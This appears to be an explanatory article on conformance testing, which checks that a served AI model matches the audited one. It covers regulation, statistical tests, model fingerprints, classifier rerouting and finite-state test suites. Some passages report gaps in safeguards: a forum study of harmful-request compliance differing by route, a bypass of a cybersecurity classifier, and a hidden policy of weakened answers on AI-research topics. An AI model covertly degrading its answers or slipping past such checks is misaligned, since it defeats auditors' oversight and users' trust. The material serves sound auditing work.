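# Conformance testing for certifying that a deployed AI model matches the approved one

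## The problem of matching a deployed model to an approved one

Conformance testing of an AI model checks whether the model in public service matches the one an auditor or regulator approved. The method comes from telecommunications, where engineers test equipment against published standards. It has become relevant to AI because most people use large models through online services that return only text, while everything else stays on the provider's servers.

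Suppose a company finishes a language model in March and gives an outside auditor private access before release. The auditor sends it several thousand requests, finds that it refuses to help with one class of dangerous tasks, and signs a report that month. In April the company opens a service under the same name, and in September a user asks it a question. The report doesn't establish that the answer comes from the system the auditor tested.

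A model's name alone is very little evidence that the deployed model is the approved one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where an auditor can record a hash, a short string computed from the program file that changes if the file is altered. Anyone who later holds the file can recompute the hash and compare. Users of an online model never hold the file. The name only directs their requests to a served system, which includes the model and everything else that shapes the answer, such as filters and hardware, and the provider can alter any part of that system without changing the name. Providers mostly do so for routine reasons, such as maintenance, capacity or a safety fix, but they could also secretly substitute something cheaper.

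Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tried to repeat an audit after a year. In the original audit, in September 2025, four models decided whether to fund a start-up whose founders differed only in name and university. By September 2026 providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route that the audit had used. The remaining model was still available under the same dated identifier and received the same prompts, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Facchini could not identify the cause, and describes an audit result as "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". A regulator that cannot check the match can re-audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly one with an uncertified system, but both options are costly,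 as Ristea and Mavroudis point out.

### Who is involved and what each can see

| Party | Part in the matter | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Builds the model, runs the service, decides when either changes | Everything |
| Auditor | Tests the model, often before release | Before release, whatever the provider allows; afterwards, usually the public interface |
| Regulator | Grants, requires or relies on the approval | The provider's documents, and more where the law gives a power to inspect |
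| User | Sends requests and relies on the answers | The answers to those requests |
| Third-party host | Runs another company's model on its own servers | Its own servers, which neither the auditor nor the user sees |

A model can differ between hosts as well as over time. Two companies may offer a model under the same name on the same day, with one serving a compressed or otherwise altered version. A customer of one company therefore cannot be certain that an audit of the other company's model applies to the one they are using.

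Services return some technical data with each answer, and providers publish documentation, but both are self-reported, so independent evidence has to come from the answers. In a black-box test, an examiner sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Each input, or sequence of inputs, sent for the comparison is called a probe. Anyone with an account can be the examiner, whether auditor, regulator or customer.

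### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) adjusted during training. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, which make up the next-token distribution. The serving software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

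How much chance enters into the pick depends on a setting called temperature. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the software picks the highest-scoring token more often. At temperature 0 it always picks that token.

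Some services report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens. (A probability of 0.67 has a natural logarithm of about −0.4.) An examiner can then get a token's probability from one reply instead of estimating it from the text of many replies.

A provider can change a model's answers in several ways while keeping the same name. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and money, which shifts the model's scores slightly but leaves it recognisably the same. The provider can also rewrite the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's text. This can change what the service refuses to do without changing the weights.

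### Comparing answers that vary

Because the software draws tokens at random, the approved model will often answer the same probe differently on two occasions. A single differing reply therefore does not prove that the served model is a different one, so the examiner uses a statistical hypothesis test to judge whether two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is that the served system is the approved model, and the examiner decides in advance which results will count against it.

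Any such rule can make two kinds of error. It can flag a provider who serves the approved model properly, and the probability of this is the false-alarm rate. It can also miss a system that differs from the approved model. The rule's power is the probability that it flags such a system.

Suppose the approved model answers "yes" to a question half the time. The examiner asks the service the question 100 times and raises a flag if it answers "yes" fewer than 40 times or more than 60. The false-alarm rate for an honest provider is about 3.5%. If the provider has substituted a model that answers "yes" 65% of the time, the test's power, or its chance of detecting the substitution, is about 83%. If the substitute answers "yes" 52% of the time, the power is only about 5%. Passing this test is therefore evidence against a large difference on that one question, but almost no evidence against a small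 one. Researchers often plan for a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the values that Facchini used to decide how often to repeat each request.

### What engineers mean by conformance

Makers of communications equipment have faced a similar problem. Machines from different manufacturers can exchange messages only if they follow the same protocol, a set of rules for what to send and how to reply, and a buyer usually cannot inspect a machine's internals to check that it does. Recommendation X.290, which the International Telecommunication Union adopted in 1988 and later revised (ITU, 1995), sets out a general method for testing this. It distinguishes the specification, which is the written standard, from the implementation, which is the product whose maker claims it follows the standard. Only the product's external behaviour has to meet the standard, so a laboratory sends it messages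 and compares the replies with the standard's requirements and with the maker's statement of what the product can do.

Each test case ends in a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, according to the glossary in *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality* from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI defines a verdict as inconclusive when the results support neither a pass nor a fail. An examiner testing an AI model needs this third verdict too, for instance when a service cuts off access after too few probes to decide.

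X.290 states that most protocols are too complex to test exhaustively, and that testing can reveal errors but cannot prove there are none. Gargantini's *Conformance Testing* models the specification as a finite-state machine, a system with finitely many internal states that reads an input, gives an output and moves to a next state. The examiner knows this machine's full diagram. The implementation is a second machine, which the examiner knows only by its outputs. It conforms if it gives the same output as the first for every possible sequence of inputs. Without further assumptions, no test can guarantee conformance, because for any test one can build a faulty machine that passes it. Guarantees become possible only when the examiner can assume something about how the implementation might be wrong, such as a limit on its number of states.

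In conformance testing for AI, the approved model serves as the specification and the served system as the implementation, but the fit is imperfect. A protocol standard states which replies are correct, but nobody has written down the correct replies of a language model, so the examiner has to collect a reference sample from the approved model. This should happen while the model is still available. A year after Facchini's first audit, an outsider using the original route could consult only stored answers for three of the four models. The replies also come as a distribution, so the verdict is statistical. Finally, one of the indispensable assumptions Gargantini lists is that the implementation does not change during testing, but a provider can update a service halfway through a test or send different customers to different versions of it.

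X.290 also does not assess a product's performance, robustness or reliability, and a matching test is just as narrow. Ristea and Mavroudis split every audit claim into two parts: that some configuration was examined and had a certain property, and that people who later use the service are reaching that configuration. A matching test checks only the second. If the auditor in the opening example overlooked a flaw in March, a perfect match in September means that the public is now using a model with that flaw. A failed match does not prove harm, because repairing a fault also changes the system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. Both the update and its withdrawal changed the service without changing its name.

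### Where the law takes the match for granted

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for AI systems in uses that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this is the process of demonstrating that a system fulfils the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission's *Article 43* page states that providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The exception is biometric systems, which may need an independent "notified body". The maker may therefore be the only one to have examined the "approved" model, in which case any later comparison would start from the maker's own records.

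An assessed system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, and treats the result as a new AI system. A system that continues to learn in use does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

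Until such a modification occurs, the first assessment stands. The provider knows whether one has occurred, but Article 43 gives outsiders no way to find out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, partly fills this gap. It lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory arm for AI, order companies to give access to the systems under its supervision and inspect their premises and records. Under the same regulation, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

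New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may rely on an audit for one year from its date. The guidance has no rule for a tool that changes within the year. It makes the employer, and expressly not the vendor, responsible for the audit, even though the employer may be unable to see when the tool changes. The audit also normally uses data from the tool's past use. If the vendor updated the tool during the period the data cover, the published figures mix results from two versions, and the employer may now be using a third.

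Neither law requires the deployed system to be identical to the approved one. The European rule allows any change that does not affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the New York guidance sets no limit on changes. An examiner who flagged every detectable difference would accuse providers who had broken no rule, so the examiner has to decide which differences count before testing begins.

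## Defining the approved system and what counts as a match

Before sending any probes, an examiner must decide which parts of the service the approval covers and how similar the served system must be to the approved one to count as a match. The approval record should include both decisions. If the parties wait until a test has failed to make them, the provider will have a reason to argue for a loose definition and its critics for a strict one.

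### The layers of a served system

The table below sorts the components that Ristea and Mavroudis count as part of a configuration into eight layers, with a suggestion of what the approval record should fix for each.

| Layer | What it does | What the record should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the score of every possible next token | The exact file |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the computer keeps in its calculations | The formats the provider may use |
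| System prompt | Gives the model instructions before the user's text | The full text, marking any part that may vary, such as the date |
| Retrieval and tools | Let the model search documents or run other programs | The list of sources and tools, since their contents will change |
| Safety classifiers and filters | Inspect requests and answers, and block some of them | Versions, thresholds and what happens after a block |
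| Sampling settings | Control how chance enters the choice of token | Default values, and the range a customer may set |
| Routing | Decides which model or server handles a request | Every model that may answer, and when |
| Serving software and hardware | Run the model | Permitted types, with a tolerance for small differences |

A provider cannot freeze all eight, because hardware fails and serving software needs security updates. A record that named one exact server set-up would be out of date almost at once. Weights and system prompts change only when somebody decides to change them, and the auditor's findings depend on them directly, so the record can specify them exactly. It should also state which layers were active during the audit. If the auditor worked through a private connection without the safety filters, the findings describe a system that the public does not use.

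### Six meanings of a match

Let $P_A(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the approved model gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and let $P_S(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the served system. At least six relations between the two could count as a match, listed here from strictest to loosest.

Two systems have identical weights when every number in their weight files is the same. This is the strictest kind of match only if the other layers, such as the system prompt, are also the same.

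Under the criterion of equal output on every input, two systems match if they always give the same answers, even if their files differ. This criterion suits systems without randomness, such as a model at temperature 0, and it is what conformance means for the finite-state machines that Gargantini describes. Two systems with different weights can meet it. For example, if a unit inside a network passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, doubling every weight leading into it and halving every weight leading out changes the file but leaves every answer the same, because computers double and halve numbers exactly.

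When answers involve chance, the natural counterpart to equal output is equal output distribution, meaning $P_S(y \mid x) = P_A(y \mid x)$ for every input $x$ and answer $y$. Two copies of one model at temperature 1 meet this condition even if their random number generators start from different values. Asked to name a cat, one copy may reply "Milo" and the other "Luna", which fails the test of equal output, but both copies have the same probability of giving each name.

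A looser relation accepts distributions within a tolerance. The examiner picks a measure of distance and a limit $\varepsilon$. One common measure is the total variation distance,

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left| P_A(y \mid x) - P_S(y \mid x) \right|$$

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of answers. In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose quantization shifts their scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.9, 1.05 and 0.05. The probabilities become about 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10, and the distance is about 0.034. The pair fails exact equality but passes with a limit of 0.05.

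The record has to include what the limit applies to. A distance of 0.034 at each token can grow to as much as 0.5 over a 20-token answer, because each early difference changes the text that follows. An average over many inputs can also hide a large change on a few of them. If a provider completely alters the answers to one request in 10,000 and leaves the rest alone, the average distance is only 0.0001, but the altered request may be the one the auditor cared about.

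A match can be defined as membership in a set of authorised deployments. Instead of a single approved configuration, there is a list of configurations in which the provider may serve the model without a new approval, and the served system matches if it is within tolerance of any of them. For example, the list might include a standard edition and a school edition whose system prompt forbids advice on alcohol. The two editions give very different answers when asked which wine goes with fish, so they are far outside any sensible tolerance of each other, but both are authorised. The list complicates the statistics because a test has to allow for every entry.

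The loosest kind of match is an equal score on an audited property, such as the share of dangerous requests that the system refuses. Another company's model may refuse 98 of 100 such requests, as the approved model does, without being on any list of authorised deployments. The two models may also fail on different requests. Being on the list does not guarantee an equal score either, unless the auditor measured the property for each entry before adding it.

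A black-box test cannot establish that two models have identical weights, as the doubled-and-halved network shows, so that standard needs evidence from inside the provider's servers, such as a hash. Requiring exactly equal output distributions becomes less fair as testing improves, because with enough probes an examiner would flag an honest provider for moving to a new type of chip. Requiring only an equal score lets through the most models, and the auditor's other findings about the approved model cannot be assumed to hold for a different model with the same refusal rate. For most approvals, the workable choice is a list of authorised deployments with a stated tolerance, plus a separate check of the audited score.

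### Whether a name keeps its meaning

Ristea and Mavroudis define terms for the link between a name and the system behind it. A resolution is a mapping from identifiers to configurations,

$$r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of identifiers, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of configurations and $\bot$ means that the identifier leads nowhere. The resolution has referential stability for an identifier $i$ over a context $C$ if every observation $c$ in that context reaches the same configuration, so that $r(i;c) = s$ throughout. The context can be a period, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a combination of these. A model name might be stable for customers in one country over a week and unstable over a year.

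In Git, a system for tracking versions of software, a commit hash always identifies the same files, while a branch name refers to the latest version. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if its identifier is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim.

Ristea and Mavroudis treat a name as unstable when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration. They set no numerical threshold for "materially", so the threshold has to come from the relation the examiner has chosen.

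Ristea and Mavroudis then tested the most detailed identifier that any provider offered. OpenAI returned a field called system_fingerprint with each answer. The company described the field as identifying the configuration that had served the request, and advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system had changed. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement used 100 requests with the same prompt, temperature 0 and a fixed seed (the starting value for the random number generator). All requests came from one US account, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

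None of the six model names came close to returning a single fingerprint. The name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints, and the most common made up 7.2% of its responses. Dated names, which are supposed to refer to one fixed version, did little better; gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163. The most stable name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37, and the most common made up 18.8% of its responses. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is stable enough to base an evaluation on.

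The fingerprints carried some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-4o pointed to that version. The other two dated GPT-4o versions shared no values with any other name in the survey. But OpenAI has never published exactly what the field encodes, and a new value might reflect a change of weights or only a different group of servers. The study therefore shows that the field cannot serve as proof of a match, but it does not show that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

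Systems with the same model name can also behave differently. In June 2026, one researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview both directly and through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The researcher ran both sets at the same time and posted the results on an online forum in August. Both routes used the same system prompt, with an instruction to be as helpful as possible and a label describing the conversation as training data. Eleven models from different companies graded the replies. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent directly to Google.

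Sending both halves of each pair through OpenRouter produced no such gap, so the test procedure was not the cause. The researcher also had OpenRouter send requests only to one Google service, then only to another. Both reported the same dated version string, but one accepted about 27% of the requests and the other 2%. These figures come from a simpler measure that counted explicit marks of acceptance in the replies.

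On that simpler measure, the rate through OpenRouter also changed over twelve days while the version string stayed the same: 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19%. Chance typically shifts a count of this size by five percentage points or less, which could explain the rise from 35 to 39% but not the fall from 57 to 19%.

This single-author study tested one model name through one router, so it cannot show how common such gaps are. OpenRouter labeled the routes, and the researcher could not see what it forwarded to Google. The study does not prove that the weights differed, since a hidden system prompt could have had the same effect. Even so, the two routes failed the loosest of the six relations, which requires only an equal score on the audited property. If a hidden prompt was the cause, both routes would have matched an approval record that specified only the weights.

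### When another model gives the answer

Some providers openly send part of their traffic to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that safety classifiers would flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer those requests, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. It also released the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of partners under the name Claude Mythos 5. Comparing only the weights would presumably show that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 match, but the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive cybersecurity.

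Because flagged requests to Fable 5 are routed to Opus 4.8, an approval of Fable 5 must state whether routing is part of the system. If the approval covers only the Fable 5 model, every answer from Opus 4.8 is a mismatch, and the examiner should set those answers aside before comparing the rest. If it covers the whole service, an answer from Opus 4.8 to a flagged request is correct behaviour, and the examiner should check that flagged requests are sent to Opus 4.8. An approval of the whole service is closer to what users receive but goes out of date faster.

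Fable 5's first two months show how quickly the system around a model can change. When the model returned from suspension on 1 July, Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By then, Opus 5 was answering the rerouted requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the retrained classifier reached the company's own apps and platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, requests to Fable 5 could therefore pass through different classifiers on different hosts. If an approval covered only the Fable 5 model, none of this would count as a change.

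The outcome also depends on how a customer connects. In Anthropic's apps, rerouting is on by default. Developers who use the programming interface get a refusal unless they opt in. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that they can accept Anthropic's default substitute or choose up to three models themselves. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it. Once a conversation has switched, later requests in it that allow rerouting can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. An examiner should therefore start a new conversation for each probe and log the model named in every response, while keeping in mind that the provider supplies that name.

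Evaluators have to record the same choice. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets them specify which substitutes may answer in place of Fable 5. In *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, Saxton (2026) cites a report by the news site Decrypt that Fable 5's score on a set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return. Only three of the twelve tasks reached Fable 5, and the benchmark scored every rerouted task as zero, so most of the apparent decline came from the classifier and the scoring rule.

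One of Fable 5's safeguards was initially hidden from users. According to the document Anthropic published with the model, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the system would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that such requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 instead. Under the original policy, an examiner would have seen unexplained weaker answers on one topic. An approval record therefore needs to list deliberate reductions in quality as well as model substitutions. This applies to more than Fable 5, since Anthropic also sends some flagged cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8.

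### Listing permitted changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for medical devices that will change after approval. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a non-binding FDA guidance document, applies this procedure to devices that contain AI. FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

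A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change, and FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop and test each change, and fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. FDA's authorisation letter cites the plan by title and version number, so it is clear later which list applies.

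For a language model, a plan might list a single change, such as storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The protocol could require the provider to run 2,000 fixed requests through both versions. It could then allow the switch only if the refusal rate on dangerous requests falls by no more than one percentage point and the average distance between the answers stays below 0.05. If the 8-bit version passes, it becomes one of the authorised deployments. If it fails and the provider serves it anyway, the provider has broken the terms of the approval, and an examiner has a written standard to cite. FDA treats a failure to follow a device's plan as a deviation, which can make the device illegal to sell.

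US law also prevents a series of small changes from moving the baseline. Device makers often win clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. The U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4* allows them to compare it only with the version that FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under a plan. A changed version can serve as the baseline only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. An examiner of language models can likewise compare every update with the reference sample from the original approved model. Otherwise ten updates, each 0.03 from the last, could leave the service 0.3 away from the model that the auditor saw, even though each update stayed within a limit of 0.05.

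These plans have had limited use so far. A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had none, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA also does not intend to review changes again when a maker carries them out under a plan. An examiner can therefore use a plan to see which configurations are allowed, but still needs a test to find out which one is running.

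Another difficulty is that a device maker may build on another company's language model, which the supplier may change on its own schedule. According to the law firm Covington (2026), FDA asked for views on change management and on such third-party models in a discussion paper of August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes one of FDA's proposals, which is to test a modified device on the same capabilities as before approval. In the terms used above, this test checks the audited score, so a device could pass even if its supplier had replaced the underlying model.

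Urgent repairs fit the procedure badly. Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 within weeks of learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the old one. No plan written before the launch could have described the new classifier in the detail that FDA recommends. A regulator of language models could create a separate category for emergency changes. The provider could make these changes immediately if it notified the regulator, supplied a new reference sample and accepted a review within a fixed number of days.

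## Deriving a complete test suite for a finite-state machine

If the approval record defines a match as equal output on every input, the examiner can use the theory of finite-state machines to derive a finite list of tests. An implementation that passes every test gives the right output for all input sequences, including the infinitely many untested ones, provided the examiner's assumption about possible faults holds. This method suits small, rule-based parts of an AI service, such as a filter that counts violations, far better than it suits the language model itself.

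### Mealy machines and equivalent states

Most of this theory uses Mealy machines, which give one output for each input. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) describes such a machine by a finite set of states $Q$ with an initial state $q_0$, a finite set of inputs $I$, a set of outputs $O$ and two functions, $\lambda$ and $\delta$. From state $q$, input $i$ produces output $\lambda(q,i)$ and takes the machine to state $\delta(q,i)$. The machine is complete if both functions are defined for every state and input.

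Consider a filter that monitors a conversation and issues a warning about consecutive disallowed requests. Input $a$ is a disallowed request and input $b$ is an ordinary one. The state is the number of disallowed requests in a row, capped at 2. Output 1 means a warning and output 0 means no warning.

| State | On input $a$ | On input $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | Output 0, go to state 1 | Output 0, stay in state 0 |
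| 1 | Output 0, go to state 2 | Output 0, go to state 0 |
| 2 | Output 1, stay in state 2 | Output 0, go to state 0 |

The user therefore gets a warning on the third consecutive disallowed request and on each one after that, until an ordinary request resets the count.

Let $\lambda(q,\sigma)$ be the sequence of outputs that an input sequence $\sigma$ produces from state $q$. Two states $q$ and $r$ are equivalent if $\lambda(q,\sigma) = \lambda(r,\sigma)$ for every sequence $\sigma$, and two machines are equivalent if their initial states are. A machine is minimal if every state is reachable and no two of its states are equivalent. The counter is minimal, and fast algorithms can reduce any other deterministic machine to a minimal one with the same behaviour.

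### Reaching and recognising each state

The examiner cannot see which state the implementation is in, so needs one set of input sequences to reach the states and another to recognise them.

A state cover $V$ is a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the specification from the initial one. It includes the empty sequence, written $\varepsilon$, which leaves the machine in its initial state. For the counter, $V = \{\varepsilon, a, aa\}$ reaches states 0, 1 and 2.

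A characterizing set $W$ is a set of input sequences whose outputs together distinguish every pair of states. For the counter, $W = \{aa\}$ is enough, because $aa$ produces 00 from state 0, 01 from state 1 and 11 from state 2. A single $a$ would not distinguish states 0 and 1, because both respond with 0.

Other machines need more than one sequence. Huang and Peleska's *Testing Safety-critical Discrete-State Systems* gives the example of a train's brake controller, which can be released, braking for the driver or braking for a speed-monitoring computer. The driver and the computer each have an "off" command, which releases the brakes only if the same source applied them. The driver's "off" command leaves the brakes released whether the controller was in "released" or "braking for the driver", so it cannot separate those two states. For the same reason, the computer's "off" command cannot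 separate "released" from "braking for the computer". No single sequence separates all three states, so $W$ contains both commands.

Applying the first command may change the state, so the examiner has to bring the controller back to the same state before trying the second. Most of these methods therefore need a reset, an operation that returns the implementation to its initial state.

### The W-method

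Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found how to turn $V$ and $W$ into a complete test suite. Let the specification have $n$ states, and assume that the implementation has at most $m$, where $m \ge n$. The suite is

$$T = V \cdot \left(I^0 \cup I^1 \cup \dots \cup I^{m-n+1}\right) \cdot W$$

where $I^j$ is the set of all input sequences of length $j$, and the dot means joining each sequence on its left to each one on its right. Every test therefore has three parts: a route to a known state, up to $m-n+1$ arbitrary inputs, and a sequence that helps to recognise the state the machine has reached. The examiner resets the implementation before each test and compares its outputs with the specification's.

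In *Test selection based on finite state models*, Fujiwara, Bochmann and colleagues set out the method's assumptions. The specification and the implementation must both be deterministic and complete, share the same inputs, and have no unreachable states. The specification must also be minimal, and the implementation must have a working reset and no more than $m$ states. An examiner can check the specification but has to take most of the conditions on the implementation on trust.

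The limit on states is the hardest condition to justify, because black-box testing cannot reveal how many states the implementation has. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. The reset can also fail. Fujiwara and colleagues note that testers of communications equipment often reset it by disconnecting and reconnecting, although the disconnect function is usually part of the protocol under test. For a chat service, the natural reset is a new conversation, which works only if the service keeps no memory of earlier ones.

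The guarantee holds only for deterministic implementations, because an implementation that sometimes takes a wrong transition may not take it during the test. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to non-deterministic automata. Its tests compare whether each machine can accept a given sequence, but a single run of a machine that makes random choices may not reveal this.

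### The counter with no extra states

Suppose first that the implementation has at most three states, as many as the counter, so that $m - n + 1 = 1$. With no input in the middle, the formula gives $aa$, $aaa$ and $aaaa$. With one, it gives $aaa$, $baa$, $aaaa$, $abaa$, $aaaaa$ and $aabaa$. An implementation that passes a test has also passed every shorter sequence that begins that test, so the examiner can drop $aa$, $aaa$ and $aaaa$. Four tests remain, with 17 inputs in total.

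| Test | Correct output | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| $aaaaa$ | 00111 | The three states exist, and $a$ leads to the right state from each |
| $baa$ | 000 | $b$ keeps the machine in state 0 |
| $abaa$ | 0000 | $b$ leads from state 1 to state 0 |
| $aabaa$ | 00000 | $b$ leads from state 2 to state 0 |

Now suppose a programmer mistakenly makes $b$ lead from state 2 to state 1 instead of state 0, so that an ordinary request lowers a full count by one instead of resetting it. On $aabaa$, the faulty filter reaches state 2 after $aa$, drops to state 1 on $b$, returns to state 2 on the next $a$ and issues a warning on the last one. Its output is 00001 instead of 00000, so it fails this test, but it passes the other three.

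Fujiwara and colleagues call this a transfer error, meaning that a transition leads to the wrong state. An output error is a wrong output on a transition. A shorter test, the transition tour, uses every transition at least once but does not check where each one leads. For the counter, the seven inputs $aaabbab$ use all six transitions. The correct filter and the faulty one both output 0010000, so the tour does not detect the error. A tour is enough only if the examiner can assume that any errors are output errors.

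Each letter in these tests stands for many possible messages, since users can phrase a disallowed request in different ways. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) gives a condition under which a few concrete inputs can represent all the others. In the machines it covers, each transition has a guard that determines which inputs trigger it. The chosen inputs must be able to satisfy every sequence of guards that some input sequence can satisfy, in both the specification and the implementation. If the filter recognises disallowed requests in English but misses the same requests in French, a suite with only English examples does not meet this condition.

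### Why passing proves equivalence

Huang and Peleska prove the method's guarantee in three steps. Let $k = m - n$ be the largest number of extra states the implementation may have.

The first step shows that the implementation has at least $n$ states. In the counter test, the sequence $aa$ produces 00 after a reset, 01 after $a$ and 11 after $aa$. A deterministic machine cannot give different responses to the same inputs from the same state, so the sequences in $V$ have led the implementation to three different states.

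At most $k$ of the implementation's states are then still unvisited. Every state is reachable, so while any remain unvisited, at least one is a single input away from a visited state. Trying every input from every visited state therefore reaches at least one new state, and at most $k$ such rounds reach them all. So extending each sequence in $V$ with every input sequence of length up to $k$ reaches every state of the implementation.

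In the last step, the examiner labels each implementation state with the only specification state that responds to $W$ in the same way. There is exactly one because $W$ distinguishes all the specification states. The suite also extends each of these routes with one more arbitrary input, followed again by $W$. Those tests show that the input produces the right output and leads to a state with the right label.

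The initial states have matching labels, and every input preserves the match while producing the correct output. By induction, the two machines agree on input sequences of any length. A finite test suite can establish this for infinitely many sequences because a machine with few states must keep revisiting them.

### Allowing for extra states

The four tests can miss a fault if the implementation has a fourth state. Suppose $b$ leads from state 2 to an extra state, X, where disallowed and ordinary requests both lead to state 0 and a disallowed request produces no warning. A user who has made two disallowed requests in a row can then send an ordinary one, followed by a disallowed one that the filter neither warns about nor counts.

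This filter passes all four tests. On $aabaa$ it gives the correct 00000, because X and state 0 both produce 00 for $aa$. The fault appears one input later, on $aabaaa$, where the correct output is 000001 but the filter gives 000000.

That sequence is in the suite for one extra state, which has eight tests and 42 inputs: $aaaaaa$, $aaabaa$, $aabaaa$, $aabbaa$, $abaaa$, $abbaa$, $baaa$ and $bbaa$. With $k$ extra states, after removing prefixes, the suite has:

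- $2^{k+1}$ tests of length $k+5$ that begin with $aa$
- $2^k$ tests of length $k+4$ that begin with $ab$
- $2^k$ tests of length $k+3$ that begin with $b$

Together they make $2^{k+2}$ tests and $2^k(4k+17)$ inputs.

| Extra states allowed | Tests | Inputs | Time at one input per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 17 | 17 seconds |
| 1 | 8 | 42 | 42 seconds |
| 2 | 16 | 100 | Under 2 minutes |
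| 10 | 4,096 | 58,368 | About 16 hours |
| 20 | 4,194,304 | 101,711,872 | Over 3 years |

The number of tests depends much more on the number of extra states than on the size of the specification. *SPYH-method* (Soucha and Bogdanov, 2018) gives a worst case of about $n^2p^{k+1}$ tests, each with at most about $2n + k$ inputs, where $n$ is the number of states in the specification, $p$ is the number of possible inputs, and $k$ is the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse mention a 55-state, 13-input model of the networking software in the FreeBSD operating system. A suite for that model could need roughly 40,000 tests with no extra states, and each extra state would multiply that number by 13.

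### Combination locks

No method with the same guarantee can avoid the exponential growth, because some machines behave normally until they receive one exact sequence of inputs. Edward Moore described such machines, which work like combination locks, in 1956.

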